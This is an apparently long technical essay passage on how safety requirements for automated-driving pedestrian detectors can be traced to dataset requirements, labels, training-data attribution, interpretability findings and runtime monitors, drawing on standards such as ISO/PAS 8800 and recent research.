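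Gauerhof and colleagues also assume that pedestrians cross only at the crossing, to keep their example simple, but they state the assumption, so an assessor can compare it with the streets where the car will drive. After the crash, Uber changed its system to consider that pedestrians might cross anywhere and to keep an object's past positions when its classification changed. In the company's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking early enough to avoid her. The simulation doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better classification and how much from the new rules for predicting her path.

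## Tracing to training and test data

Suppose an ML safety requirement is that the model shall detect pedestrians in dark clothing at dusk, and the current model misses too many of them. The team will collect more images of such pedestrians, draw boxes around them, and train the model again rather than edit its weights by hand. Developers specify and change the data, so it is the nearest thing they have to source code and an obvious place to end a trace.

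*Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) makes the comparison using the aviation software standard DO-178C. Under that standard, engineers refine requirements into low-level requirements, which a programmer can turn into code without further information. Pedestrian detection has no low-level requirements, because engineers who could specify the task in that much detail would program it directly and not need a network.

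A training program, however, also works from a complete set of inputs: the training data, the network's architecture and the training settings, down to the random seeds and software versions. Aravantinos and Diehl replace the low-level requirements and the software architecture with these inputs, and the source code with the weights and the code that runs them.

The comparison makes training data seem somewhat more like low-level requirements than it is. A reviewer can check whether a programmer has followed a low-level requirement, but nobody can predict how one more training image will change the network's weights.

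### Links to a specification and links to images

A team can link an ML safety requirement to a *data requirement*, a checkable condition on the data such as "at least 2,000 training images shall show pedestrians in dark clothing at dusk". It can also link the safety requirement to the individual images. An assessor needs the data requirement to judge whether the team asked for the right data, and the images to check whether the team got that data.

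Links to images easily become meaningless. Aravantinos and Diehl give the example of a requirement to recognise obstacles in an urban context. If the car drives only in towns, every image in the dataset is urban and traces to this requirement, so the links don't show why a particular image is there.

One proposal is to put a *domain coverage model* between the requirement and the images. The model divides "urban" into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts. Each image links to the part it shows, and each part links to the requirement. A part without images means there is a gap in the data. An image that fits no part either is unnecessary or shows something the engineers forgot to include, much as an unexecuted line of code reveals a missing requirement or a forgotten branch. The model can also expose misunderstandings about, for example, whether a stretch of motorway inside the city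 limits counts as urban.

Choosing the level of detail is difficult. A part that links to too many images is too broad to justify any of them, but if too few images link to each part, the team will never fill all the parts. Aravantinos and Diehl don't define "too many" or "too few", and they accept that engineers may have to revise the model after seeing the data.

SAFECOMP 2019 rejected the paper, and Aravantinos and Diehl published the reviews with it. One reviewer objected that the coverage model "does not give any confidence that a trained DNN will fulfill" its high-level requirements. The objection is correct, because code reviewers can check conventional code against its low-level requirements but can't check a weight file against a folder of images.

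### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires of a dataset

According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to define a lifecycle for their datasets that covers gathering and creating the data, safety analysis, verification, validation, management and maintenance. The lifecycle must allow the dataset to change when the AI safety requirements change or when deployment reveals a shortcoming.

Developers must also identify which properties of the data matter for safety. They must analyse how the dataset could fall short, why, and whether the shortfall could lead the AI system to violate a safety requirement. The dataset requirements must specify countermeasures for these shortfalls. Finally, they must ensure traceability between the dataset requirements and the AI safety requirements. The developers of SMIRK, a research system that brakes for pedestrians, record such links in a matrix. None of the rules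 Hawkins lists requires a link from a safety requirement to each image.

In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm, turn these rules into a more detailed framework. They derive dataset requirements from each AI safety requirement and each aspect of the operational design domain (the roads, weather, speeds and traffic the car is designed for). They derive further requirements from the safety properties in ISO/PAS 8800, which include accuracy, completeness, representativeness and independence.

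For the safety analysis, they recommend four established methods:

- **Hazard and operability study (HAZOP).** Engineers apply guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to a planned dataset. For images of pedestrians at dusk, "no" might reveal that the recording crews always finished work before sunset, and "wrong" that labellers sometimes included a long shadow in the box.
- **Fault tree analysis.** Engineers start from a hazard, such as failing to brake for a pedestrian, and work back to possible causes in the data, such as too few examples.
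- **Failure mode and effects analysis.** They start from a single fault, such as a labelling error, and work forward to its effects.
- **System-theoretic process analysis.** They look for unsafe interactions in the whole process, including shifts between the conditions in the dataset and those on the road.

These analyses are probably the most valuable part of the framework because they start from what could go wrong. The sample requirements are much weaker. One asks for a test dataset of at least 2,200 frames, and another for at least 10,000 annotated images for training and validation. Abbaspour and colleagues apply boundary-value tests to the second, so 10,000 images pass and 9,999 fail, but 10,000 annotated copies of one photograph would also pass. The two-second limit in the brake function came from the stopping distance, whereas the 10,000-image minimum doesn't correspond to any change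 in the car.

Abbaspour and colleagues' treatment of independence is more useful. If a team splits a video at random, neighbouring frames end up in both the training and the test data, and the model does well on test images that it has practically seen before. Recording both datasets on the same streets has a similar effect. They cite work on two public driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, which include the same places in their training and test data. When researchers separated the data by location, the measured performance of mapping networks fell significantly. A trace to a test image should therefore include the place and time of recording, because an assessor can't rule out this kind of leakage without them.

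### Five requirements on 52,000 German images

In Hawkins's road-sign example for BSI, the team derives five data requirements, DR1 to DR5, from the requirements on performance (MLR1) and robustness (MLR2). The car is meant for UK roads, but the data consists of about 52,000 images from German roads, covering 43 classes of sign. The team sets aside 20% of the images in each class for internal testing during development.

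| Data requirement, shortened | How the team checks it | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **DR1, relevance:** images are sufficiently representative of those from the car's camera | The recording camera is a different one, but has comparable performance and the same resolution | How similar is "sufficiently"; whether the camera position matches |
| **DR2, relevance:** all signs in the images are signs found on UK roads | The team removes images with signs that the UK does not use | Signs that exist only in the UK |
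| **DR3, accuracy:** each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Labellers receive training; reviewers check random samples | Boxes that are too large; signs without a box |
| **DR4, balance:** every sign in the UK regulations has the same number of samples | The team merges rare wildlife warnings into one class and uses fewer speed-limit images | Whether the wording of DR4 still applies |
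| **DR5, completeness:** samples represent every viable combination of conditions | The team compares the distribution of conditions and adds synthetic images where heavy rain is scarce | Combinations with no images |

German data can pass the first two checks, with a comparable camera and signs that are all valid in the UK, and still be wrong for British roads. Germans drive on the right and Britons on the left, so most roadside signs appear on opposite sides of the image. A network trained on German data may learn to associate signs with the right side.

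The data does not meet DR4 as written. DR4 requires equal numbers of every sign in the UK regulations, but removing German signs does not add any that exist only in the UK. Merging the wildlife warnings may be safe, since a driver should slow down for any of the animals, but the team should then change DR4 and record why. Otherwise, an assessor following the trace would find a requirement that the data does not meet.

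The dataset has too few images to meet DR5. The 1,728 combinations in MLR2 come from four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage. Hawkins describes completeness as covering the conditions for all classes of sign, so with 43 classes, one image per combination would take 74,304 images. Excluding sun glare in the dark as not "viable" leaves 1,296 combinations per class, or 55,728 in total, which is still more than the whole dataset. Synthetic images can fill the gaps, and the team makes them with simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain. But an assessor who follows the trace for heavy rain then reaches images from another neural network, and the only stated check that they are realistic is random sampling.

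A more practical requirement would be to cover every pair of conditions, such as heavy rain with a damaged sign. There are only 183 pairs, each image covers 15 of them, and a balanced dataset of this size has about 1,200 images per class. Covering pairs would still miss hazards that need three conditions at once. The *verification data* is labelled data kept out of development and used only for the independent test. Hawkins's team asks experts for especially difficult combinations for this data, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light.

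### Pedestrians without a label

DR3 specifies what a box must look like but doesn't require every sign to have one. This omission is serious because missing boxes are the main labelling error in the datasets that researchers have re-examined. If a pedestrian in a training image has no box, the loss function penalises a correct detection as a false alarm, which makes the network less likely to detect similar people. In a test image, detecting the unlabelled pedestrian lowers the network's score, while missing them has no effect on it.

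KITTI is a public collection of street scenes that researchers have used for years to train and compare detectors. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) had annotators search its images again for pedestrians and asked at least 11 people about each candidate. They compared the results with the 896 original pedestrian boxes in a subset of 1,497 images. They found 97 missing pedestrians and 109 badly placed boxes, counting only clear cases at least 25 pixels high and excluding areas that KITTI's creators had marked "don't care". With these restrictions, the original labels were missing or inaccurate for about 18% of the pedestrians, compared with 49% without them.

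The range is even wider in the same group's later work on all seven KITTI classes. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) count 22,710 missing objects, equal to 57% of the original labels, including small ones, uncertain ones and those in "don't care" areas. The number falls to 961, or 2.4%, when they count only clear cases at least 40 pixels high.

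A safety team can't simply adopt the lower figure. KITTI's camera has a focal length of about 720 pixels, so an adult 1.7 metres tall is about 24 pixels high at 50 metres and reaches 40 pixels at about 31 metres. The strict count therefore leaves out many of the pedestrians covered by a requirement to detect people from 50 metres. The data requirement should state the smallest pedestrian height, in pixels, that needs a label and derive it from the detection distance.

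Labels also affect the test results. When Penquitt and colleagues scored YOLOv8-L, a widely used detector, against the new labels, its average precision on KITTI fell from 74.7% to 26.7%. Much of this fall probably comes from objects that the detector had learned to ignore from the original labels. On COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, its score fell only from 51.7% to 47.8%.

Automatic methods find only some of the label errors. The tools in the 2025 study, which look for disagreements between the labels and a detector's output, missed up to 66% of the errors. In the 2026 study, three specialised methods did worse than simply sorting the detector's unmatched boxes by confidence. Even sorting by confidence, at its best setting on KITTI, found only 62% of the errors, and 43% of its alarms were false.

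Low-quality relabelling strategies added more errors than they removed, and asking annotators only whether a box contained a pedestrian introduced several hundred new errors. The careful procedure took almost four minutes of annotators' time per box, so a million boxes would take about 30 person-years. Few teams will do this for all their training data, but it may be feasible for verification data, where a wrong label directly distorts the evidence.

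### From the data to the trained network

Even with good labels and a complete dataset, the trace stops before it reaches the network. Aravantinos and Diehl rule out linking single weights to the images that influenced them most, because nobody can interpret a single weight. They suggest tracing the engineers' decisions instead. Engineers make these decisions by trial and error, so each new version of the network should link to the previous version and to that version's score on an agreed metric. An assessor can then check that every change was an improvement.

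The reviewer who had objected to the coverage model called this proposal an "excellent combination of design and testing traceability". This praise seems too generous, because the same objection applies here. A network could improve from a recall of 0.60 to 0.80 in ten well-documented steps and still fall short of the required 0.95. The overall metric could also rise because the network gets better in daylight, even though its recall at dusk falls.

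Aravantinos and Diehl admit that developers could cheat by presenting their final version as a first attempt that happened to work. They consider requiring developers to start from an approved simple network and add one layer at a time, but worry that this would exclude designs that show a benefit only after several layers have been added. Their proposals also assume a fixed dataset, but makers of automated cars keep collecting data.

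*Training-data attribution* links images to behaviour more directly, by estimating how a network's output would change if a particular training image had been left out or given more weight. If the car fails to detect a woman in a dark coat, engineers could look for the training images that contributed most to the error. They might find a set of dusk scenes in which the labellers had overlooked people.

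The direct way to measure an image's influence is to remove it and train again. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes this as typically infeasible, since a dataset of a million images would need a million training runs. An *influence function* estimates the result from a single run. Once training has settled, the slopes of the loss for all the images balance out. Giving image i slightly more weight disturbs the balance, and the network's weights shift until they restore it. The effect on the loss for another image j is

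influence of i on j = −gⱼᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

Here gᵢ and gⱼ are the slopes of the loss on images i and j with respect to every weight. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how quickly the slopes change as the weights change. A negative result means image i helps the network with image j. For a network with 100 million weights, H has 10¹⁶ entries, so practical methods approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has settled at a minimum, which is rarely true of deep networks.

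Recent results on reliability vary widely. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. They removed random sets of 1% of the training images and retrained. Their predicted losses had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, where 1 means a perfect ranking, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. They calculated the training images' influence through the entire training process and kept everything else fixed, including the starting weights and the order of the images. Their method therefore predicts how one specific network would have turned out, and it needs training that responds smoothly to small changes in the data.

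Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, tested two methods of estimating how leaving an example out of one training step affects a small network that recognises handwritten digits. With the largest step size, the rank correlations between the estimated and measured effects were only 0.015 and 0.090, so the estimates were almost useless. With a step size a hundred times smaller, the correlations were 0.53 and 0.79. The better method took account of the optimiser used to train the network, while the other assumed a simpler one. An assessor can't judge an attribution result without knowing training details such as the step size and optimiser.

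Influence estimates can also change for reasons as trivial as the order of the training examples. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) swapped two training examples in another small digit classifier. One of them had a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later. A team that deletes images because they seemed harmful in one training run may find that they don't matter in the next.

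Plausible results do not show that an attribution method works. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) compares methods that look for the training images behind a generated picture. For a picture of skateboarding, every method returned skateboarding scenes, including methods that rank images only by visual similarity, without using the network. The similarity methods did relatively poorly when researchers removed the selected images to measure their actual effect. If an attribution tool returns images of pedestrians at dusk to explain a missed pedestrian at dusk, it may have done no more than an image search.

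Some evidence also comes from driving, although not from pedestrian detectors. *PAD* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much individual example drives help networks that plan a car's path from camera images. Adding the best quarter of a pool of synthetic drives to the real training data raised one planner's score on a driving benchmark from 84.8 to 88.3. Adding a random quarter raised it to 85.7, and adding the entire pool raised it to 85.5. But the drives ranked markedly differently for different types of planner, so a link from an example to its effect holds for one network and may not hold after a redesign.

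Engineers can therefore already use attribution to choose data and find suspicious images, provided they confirm the important findings by retraining. It is too fragile to serve as a link in a safety case, at least until someone shows that it works on a full-size detector with the manufacturer's training procedure.

### Two networks from one dataset

Training on the same dataset can yield different networks because the starting weights and the order of the images vary, as Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. Suppose a team trains its pedestrian detector twice, and one network relies more on the stripes of zebra crossings than the other. The links from the safety requirements to the data requirements and images are equally valid for both. An assessor can use these links to confirm that the developers asked for images of people crossing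 away from the stripes, obtained them and labelled them properly, but not to find out which network relies more on the stripes.

Links from a safety requirement to data are more conclusive when the data is missing. If the dataset contains nobody crossing away from a crosswalk, the assessor has good reason to hold back the car until the team collects such images or shows by other means that the network can handle this case. Images of ten thousand such people would show only that the network had examples to learn from, and the assessor would still have to find out whether it learned from them.

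## Tracing to the inside of the network

To find out which of two networks relies on the stripes, an assessor could try to look inside both. A human-interpretable model of the network, the second endpoint on Borg, Englund and Durán's list, would make this possible. RISE later joined a project called SAFEXPLAIN. According to the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC), the project aims for deep learning that can explain why it satisfies safety requirements, "with end-to-end traceability".

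Such a trace could start from a requirement in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), the safety case for the SMIRK braking system. SMIRK's recognition component shall identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the radar gives less than four seconds to a collision. A trace to the brake function leads to a line of code that a reviewer can read. To be worth as much, a trace into the network would have to provide:

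1. named parts of the network that carry the concept "pedestrian"
2. evidence that these parts cause the network to report a pedestrian
3. evidence that nothing else decides whether it does
4. the same parts, or recognisable counterparts, after the team trains the network again.

### Heatmaps of detected pedestrians

A heatmap colours the pixels of an image according to how much each contributed to an output. It is the most familiar form of *feature attribution*, which divides the credit for an output among the inputs. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (Florez-Zela, 2026) tested heatmaps on YOLOv8s, a smaller version of YOLOv8-L. The test used 300 detected pedestrians from each of PIE and JAAD, two datasets recorded from moving cars.

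The main method, D-RISE, needs no access to the inside of the network. A program crops the image around the detected pedestrian, then hides random parts of the crop 2,000 times. Each time, it records the detector's response, which is a box's confidence multiplied by its overlap with the original box. Pixels that tend to be visible when the response is high get a high value.

To check the heatmap, the program blacks out the pixels with the highest values first and plots how the detector's response falls. If the heatmap marks the pixels the detector relies on, the response should drop quickly and leave a small area under the curve. But the area depended heavily on how strongly the detector responded before any pixels were blacked out, with a rank correlation of 0.70 on PIE and 0.82 on JAAD. A weak detection starts low, so its area tends to be small even if its heatmap is poor. A team that didn't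 know this might conclude that its heatmaps are most reliable for the pedestrians the detector responds to most weakly. When Florez-Zela compared detections of similar strength, the heatmaps were still less faithful on PIE than on JAAD over the middle of the range, so a check on one dataset may not hold on other roads.

Heatmaps of this kind also require a detection, so there are none for the pedestrians the detector misses, who are the ones an assessor would most want to ask about. Of the 6,000 labelled pedestrians sampled from each dataset, the detector had no sufficiently overlapping box for 1,614 on PIE and 1,253 on JAAD, even with its confidence threshold at 0.001.

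*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, summarises earlier findings that some heatmap methods can be insensitive to the network's weights, and that several rank pixels hardly better than chance. If a heatmap stays the same when the weights change, it can't be evidence about the weights. Even a perfect heatmap would identify pixels rather than parts of the network. It could show that a pedestrian's legs mattered in one image, but not what in the network responded to them or whether it would respond to legs in the next image.

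### Directions for heads, torsos and legs

Concept directions refer to the inside of the network. For each image, a layer produces a long list of numbers, its *activations*, which form a point in a space with many dimensions. Engineers collect image patches that show a concept, such as a head, and patches that show other things. They run both sets through the network and train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The classifier's weights define a direction in the space, and the further a point lies in that direction, the more strongly the activations indicate a head.

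Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, found directions for heads, torsos and legs in three object detectors. They fitted each direction 15 times from different starting conditions and compared the results by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In YOLOv5s, the mean cosine was between 0.86 and 0.98, depending on the layer, when they averaged the activations over all positions in the image, but only between 0.35 and 0.71 when they kept the positions separate. In the best layer of another detector, SSD, the averaged directions separated the three concepts with an F1 score of 0.96 out of 1.

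This is good evidence that the detectors' layers contain something that corresponds to parts of a person, at least for people close to the camera. Mikriukov and colleagues took their patches from people whose boxes covered at least 20,000 pixels, and pasted the patches onto random noise. A standing adult with a box that size is roughly 220 pixels tall, which puts them about five and a half metres from KITTI's camera, whereas the requirement in the earlier example was to detect pedestrians from 50 metres.

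They also suggest a way to study missed pedestrians. Detectors compute many boxes and discard those with low confidence, so engineers can take the discarded box that best overlaps the missed person and examine how each concept affected its score.

But a classifier can find a direction that the network never uses. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) argues that, for features in general, even a perfect match between a direction and a concept is only a correlation until an experiment shows that changing the activations along that direction changes the behaviour as expected.

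### Switching features off in a driving planner

Engineers who want to change one part of a network at a time need parts they can separate. Single neurons are poor candidates because they often respond to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small additional network that learns, without labels, to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of directions, most of which have a coefficient of zero for any one input. Each direction is called a *feature*, and people name features by looking at the images that activate them most.

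*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes how to switch a feature off. A program converts the activations into features, sets one feature to zero, converts the result back and runs the remaining layers. It repeats this with a random feature, and again with no feature changed, because the conversion itself distorts the activations.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) turned features up rather than off. Their network, a planner, turns a camera image, the car's recent motion and the intended route directly into a path. They extracted 384 features from its last block and used an image generator to edit real scenes, turning green lights red in 193, adding a stop sign in 46 and adding a pedestrian in 145. They measured how each feature responded to an edit and, separately, how much harder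 the planner braked when they turned the feature up. If a feature that responds to the added pedestrian represents a reason to stop, turning it up should also make the car brake.

The features' responses to edits were only weakly related to their effects on braking. For the most responsive features, the two had the same sign in 61% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation was 0.172, so the response accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the effect on braking. These figures combine pedestrians with lights and stop signs. Some of the edits were also poor tests, such as one involving a pedestrian on a pavement well away from the car's path. Gagvani and colleagues tested single planned paths and did not let the planner drive, so it is unclear how the features would behave over a whole approach to a pedestrian.

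A feature's name can also be a bad guide to its effect. The feature with the strongest reliable effect on braking belongs to a group labeled "high-speed straight driving". An assessor who saw only the images that activate this group would be unlikely to expect it to contain a feature that causes braking.

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, got a much clearer effect from a different planner, GTRS, which scores many candidate paths and chooses the best. When they switched off three of 256 features, the overall score on a driving benchmark rose from 0.496 to 0.593. The car stayed on the drivable area more often (from 0.746 to 0.875) but made less progress (from 0.638 to 0.538). These features clearly influence the driving, whereas the directions for heads and legs have no demonstrated effect. However, the features have no names, unlike those directions. Motzkus and Bernhard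 selected them for their harmful or strong influence on several of the planner's scores, or for their correlation with such a feature, and don't say what any of them stands for on the road.

Their results also raise a doubt about whether the interpretable model is faithful to the network. The planner scores 0.524 without an autoencoder. They tested it with several autoencoders inserted, and those that reproduced at least 98% of the variation in the activations gave scores from 0.418 to 0.552. So a small loss in the activations can change the driving a lot. If the team analyses the network through an autoencoder but ships the network without it, the trace ends in a model that drives differently from the car.

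### Circuits and the links they leave out

Features describe one layer at a time. *Circuit analysis* tries to find how parts work together across layers to produce a behaviour, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. Motzkus and Bernhard use a short version that links the features of one layer to the planner's separate scores for collisions, traffic lights, progress and so on:

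1. They estimate the influence of every feature on every score from the slope of the score and the feature's deviation from its average.
2. For the features with the largest estimates, they replace the feature with its average and measure how much the score really changes.
3. They delete every link that is weaker than a set fraction of the strongest link to that score.

They applied this to features that respond to a car ahead. For paths that would hit that car, the features had much more influence on the collision scores, as they should. But the features also influenced the traffic-light score. A car close ahead often means a junction or a red light, and the planner had apparently learned that association.

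A circuit like this can reveal an unwanted dependence, but it can't show that nothing else matters. The second step tests only the leading candidates, and the third deletes weak links that might add up to a strong influence. Two features may also do the same job, so removing only one changes nothing. Testing every pair of 256 features would take 32,640 experiments, and testing every group of three would take about 2.8 million, each with many images. The results would still hold only for those images. A person in a wheelchair might activate a part of the network that no pedestrian in the experiments had activated.

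*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* proposes a useful measure of how selectively a feature affects its target. *Ablation specificity* is the effect of switching a feature off on its target, divided by the average effect on everything else. Suppose that switching off a "pedestrian" feature lowers the pedestrian score by 0.60 and changes the scores for other classes by 0.05 on average. The specificity is 12, whereas a value near 1 would suggest that switching the feature off disrupts the network generally. The team then knows that the feature does little apart from detecting pedestrians, but not whether other features can also make the network report a pedestrian or prevent it from doing so.

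### The same feature from a second run

None of these driving studies trained the network a second time to see whether the same parts reappeared. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, ran an easier test on two general-purpose vision networks, training only the autoencoder again from a different random start. Li then paired each feature with its closest counterpart from the second run, switched off the two features one at a time, and compared the changes in the network's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

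Between 12% and 70% of the pairs passed, depending on the network, the layer and the number of features. No pair passed when the second autoencoder had random directions, so chance does not explain the agreement. But in the worst case, nearly 90% of features had no match with the same effect.

The weights in Li's experiment were identical, but two analysts using the same method could still have given an assessor different lists of parts. This is a bigger problem for a trace than a change after retraining would be, because teams already have to redo traces when they change code and could do the same for a new weight file.

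### Nineteen criteria from four documents

The standards may accept explanations that fall short of a complete trace. In *Output Type Before Quality* (2026), Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues at NVIDIA derived 19 criteria for explanatory evidence from ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and the AMLAS guidance. They then judged whether the type of output from each of six classes of method could meet each criterion in principle, regardless of how well the method was applied.

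| Method | What it produces | Satisfies | Partly satisfies | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | A graph with arrows from causes to effects, and the size of each effect | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | A path from an effect back to its causes | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual explanation | A changed input that would have changed the output | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | A ranked list of how much each input contributed | 4 | 6 | 9 |
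| Chain-of-causation trace | Reasons in words, from the driving model itself | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | A heatmap | 2 | 3 | 14 |

One criterion, for example, requires a directed causal path from an input condition to hazardous behaviour. It comes from ISO/PAS 8800's description of how a triggering condition leads to an error that spreads through the system. A structural causal model meets this criterion because it has arrows, but SHAP does not because it gives only a ranked list. The causal methods clearly lead in hazard identification, data management and incident investigation. In the other four stages of development and operation, at least one other method does as well or better.

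The scores depend on how Priyadershi and colleagues interpret two requirements in the standards. They take a requirement for causal evidence to mean evidence of what would happen if someone intervened, not just a well-reasoned account. They take a requirement that developers identify insufficiencies in the data to include finding out which triggering conditions are under-represented. They acknowledge that other readings would favour the causal methods less. The first interpretation largely determines the result, because structural causal models are designed to calculate the effects of interventions. They also did the scoring themselves, and plan to have outside raters repeat it.

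They then tried three of the methods on an NVIDIA driving model, using 1,996 real driving clips that they altered in seven ways. With the structural causal model, they found that brightness, darkness and random noise affected the planned path, but found no effect from fog, motion blur, rain or a blocked sensor. Loosening the statistical threshold from 0.01 to 0.05 revealed an effect from fog, and loosening it to 0.10 revealed nothing more. Yet a simple comparison of the clips before and after each alteration showed an effect for all seven. The structural causal model therefore missed these effects because its statistical test had trouble detecting small effects in sparse data.

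A program trained to diagnose the cause of a deviation from the deviation's later signs was right 30.4% of the time, slightly less often than if it had always guessed the most common cause, which would have been right 30.8% of the time.

A method can thus produce the kind of evidence a standard calls for and still get the facts wrong. An assessor given this graph would see no arrow from rain to the planned path, and might conclude that the car can safely drive in rain. The simple comparison is arguably better causal evidence than the graph, because Priyadershi and colleagues altered the clips themselves and could see what changed, which makes it an experiment. They treat it as a correlational screen that could support the causal evidence, which seems too modest.

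Even a correct graph would not have provided a trace into the network. Its variables are quantities such as the severity of a brightness change and the deviation of the planned path, and none of them represents a part inside the driving model.

### Weights that no requirement explains

In the brake software, tracing from the code up to the requirements revealed the forgotten branch for the diagnostic cable, which was unintended functionality. It is less clear whether a neural network's weights should also count as unintended functionality when they can't be traced to any requirement.

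If they did, every network would fail, since all its weights are of this kind. The question makes more sense for dependences, such as the influence of a car ahead on the traffic-light score. No requirement calls for that influence, so it resembles the forgotten branch. But it isn't always wrong, since human drivers also take a stationary car as a hint that the light is red. The dependence becomes dangerous when the hint is false, for example when the car ahead drives through a red light. A sensible rule would count a dependence as unintended functionality if it could make the car violate a safety requirement.

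Showing that a network has no such dependences would require a complete list of its features, and Motzkus and Bernhard consider it generally infeasible to give every feature a clear meaning. Some of what the network computes also has no feature at all, since Li's autoencoders left about 10% of the variation unexplained in two of the settings. Gagvani and colleagues excluded 125 of their 384 features from the search for groups because each was active in fewer than 0.5% of scenes, too few for reliable statistics. This was reasonable for their purpose, but the forgotten branch also ran only rarely, so a search with this cutoff could miss something like it.

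Experiments have also had poor results in finding unwanted dependences without knowing in advance what they are. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image classifiers to rely on a planted cue: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then tried to detect this reliance with heatmaps, concept directions and rankings of influential training images. Heatmaps and concept directions revealed the cue when it was easy to see and the researchers knew to look for it, but no method conclusively revealed an unknown cue. Some heatmaps also indicated a dependence on the cue in classifiers that did not have one.

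In a blinded study, 200 people used such explanations to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for use. Participants who hadn't heard about the possible cues could not detect the problem with any of the methods. Those who had heard about them succeeded only with concept directions, and only when the cues were visible. Adebayo and colleagues used X-rays and pictures of dogs, and did not test sparse autoencoders, which can reveal features that nobody thought to look for. Still, there is no obvious reason why detecting such problems would be easier with street scenes, which have far more objects in each image.

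### Wrong cues as supporting evidence

Incomplete internal evidence may still be useful. Priyadershi and colleagues argue similarly that a method that can't supply the evidence a standard requires may still suggest possible triggers and help engineers decide what to investigate first. The driving studies support this. Besides the link between cars ahead and traffic lights, Motzkus and Bernhard found that removing the rear camera from another planner, iPad, made no difference to its features, which would matter to a team whose safety case relied on that camera.

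Such evidence is much stronger when it reveals a problem than when it doesn't. If engineers find that a detector depends on zebra stripes, they can confirm it by testing the detector on people who cross where there are none. If they find nothing, they may have used the wrong method or looked for the wrong cue. A plausible picture may also reassure people who should remain sceptical. A working group in *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)*, edited by Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel (2019), proposed that something is an explanation only if it makes a representative member of its audience understand the matter. By that definition, a heatmap centred on a pedestrian explains little to an assessor who wants to know whether the detector will find other pedestrians.

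Training-data attribution can also help engineers find where a wrong cue came from, as *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) showed with a patch planted in training images. Monitors can use a network's activations without anyone having to identify what their parts represent. *LFA* (2026) trains such a monitor to recognise frames in which a detector has missed an object.

A wrong cue that the model relies on belongs at the top of a trace. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the team can record a dependence on zebra stripes as the source of a new requirement that the model shall detect pedestrians equally well away from the stripes. The team can then trace that requirement down to new training images and a separate test.

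## Tracing to a monitor around the network

If engineers can't follow a trace into the network, they could end it at a simpler component outside. They would treat the network as opaque, give the safety requirement to a runtime monitor and check the monitor like any other code. This monitor is the "safety cage" on the 2017 list. Englund, Borg and Duran (2017) describe the plan in more detail in *SMILE*, the public report on their project. A manufacturer would develop the network under ordinary quality management, with no ASIL, and verify the "comparably simple and deterministic" cage with conventional methods, or perhaps even prove it correct. When the network left the region in which it works safely, the cage would trigger a safe reaction, such as falling back on simpler algorithms.

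The standards make tracing to a monitor attractive. As *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains, AI models fall within the scope of ISO/PAS 8800, while parts of the system without AI stay under ISO 26262. A monitor in ordinary code can therefore have the same reviews, tests and coverage measurements as the brake function, and its trace ends at a line of code that an assessor can read. But the trace is only useful if the monitor detects when the network has missed a pedestrian, which depends on the design.

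### Checks for unfamiliar images

The monitor that Englund and colleagues had in mind looks for *out-of-distribution* inputs, those unlike the data the network was trained on. In one common design, a program runs the training images through the network and stores the activations. In the car, the monitor measures how far the activations for each new image lie from the nearest stored ones and raises an alarm above a set distance. This can catch mud on the lens, or snow if the training data has none.

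An out-of-distribution monitor can't be expected to notice when the detector misses a pedestrian in an ordinary street on an ordinary day, because nothing about the image is unfamiliar. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) measured this gap in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*. They ran the detector YOLOv8-L on 2,693 COCO images of people, similar to its training images, and labelled an image unsafe if the detector missed anyone. They then tested how well three out-of-distribution methods could tell safe images from unsafe ones. On their measure, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect, the three methods scored between 52.5% and 54.3%.

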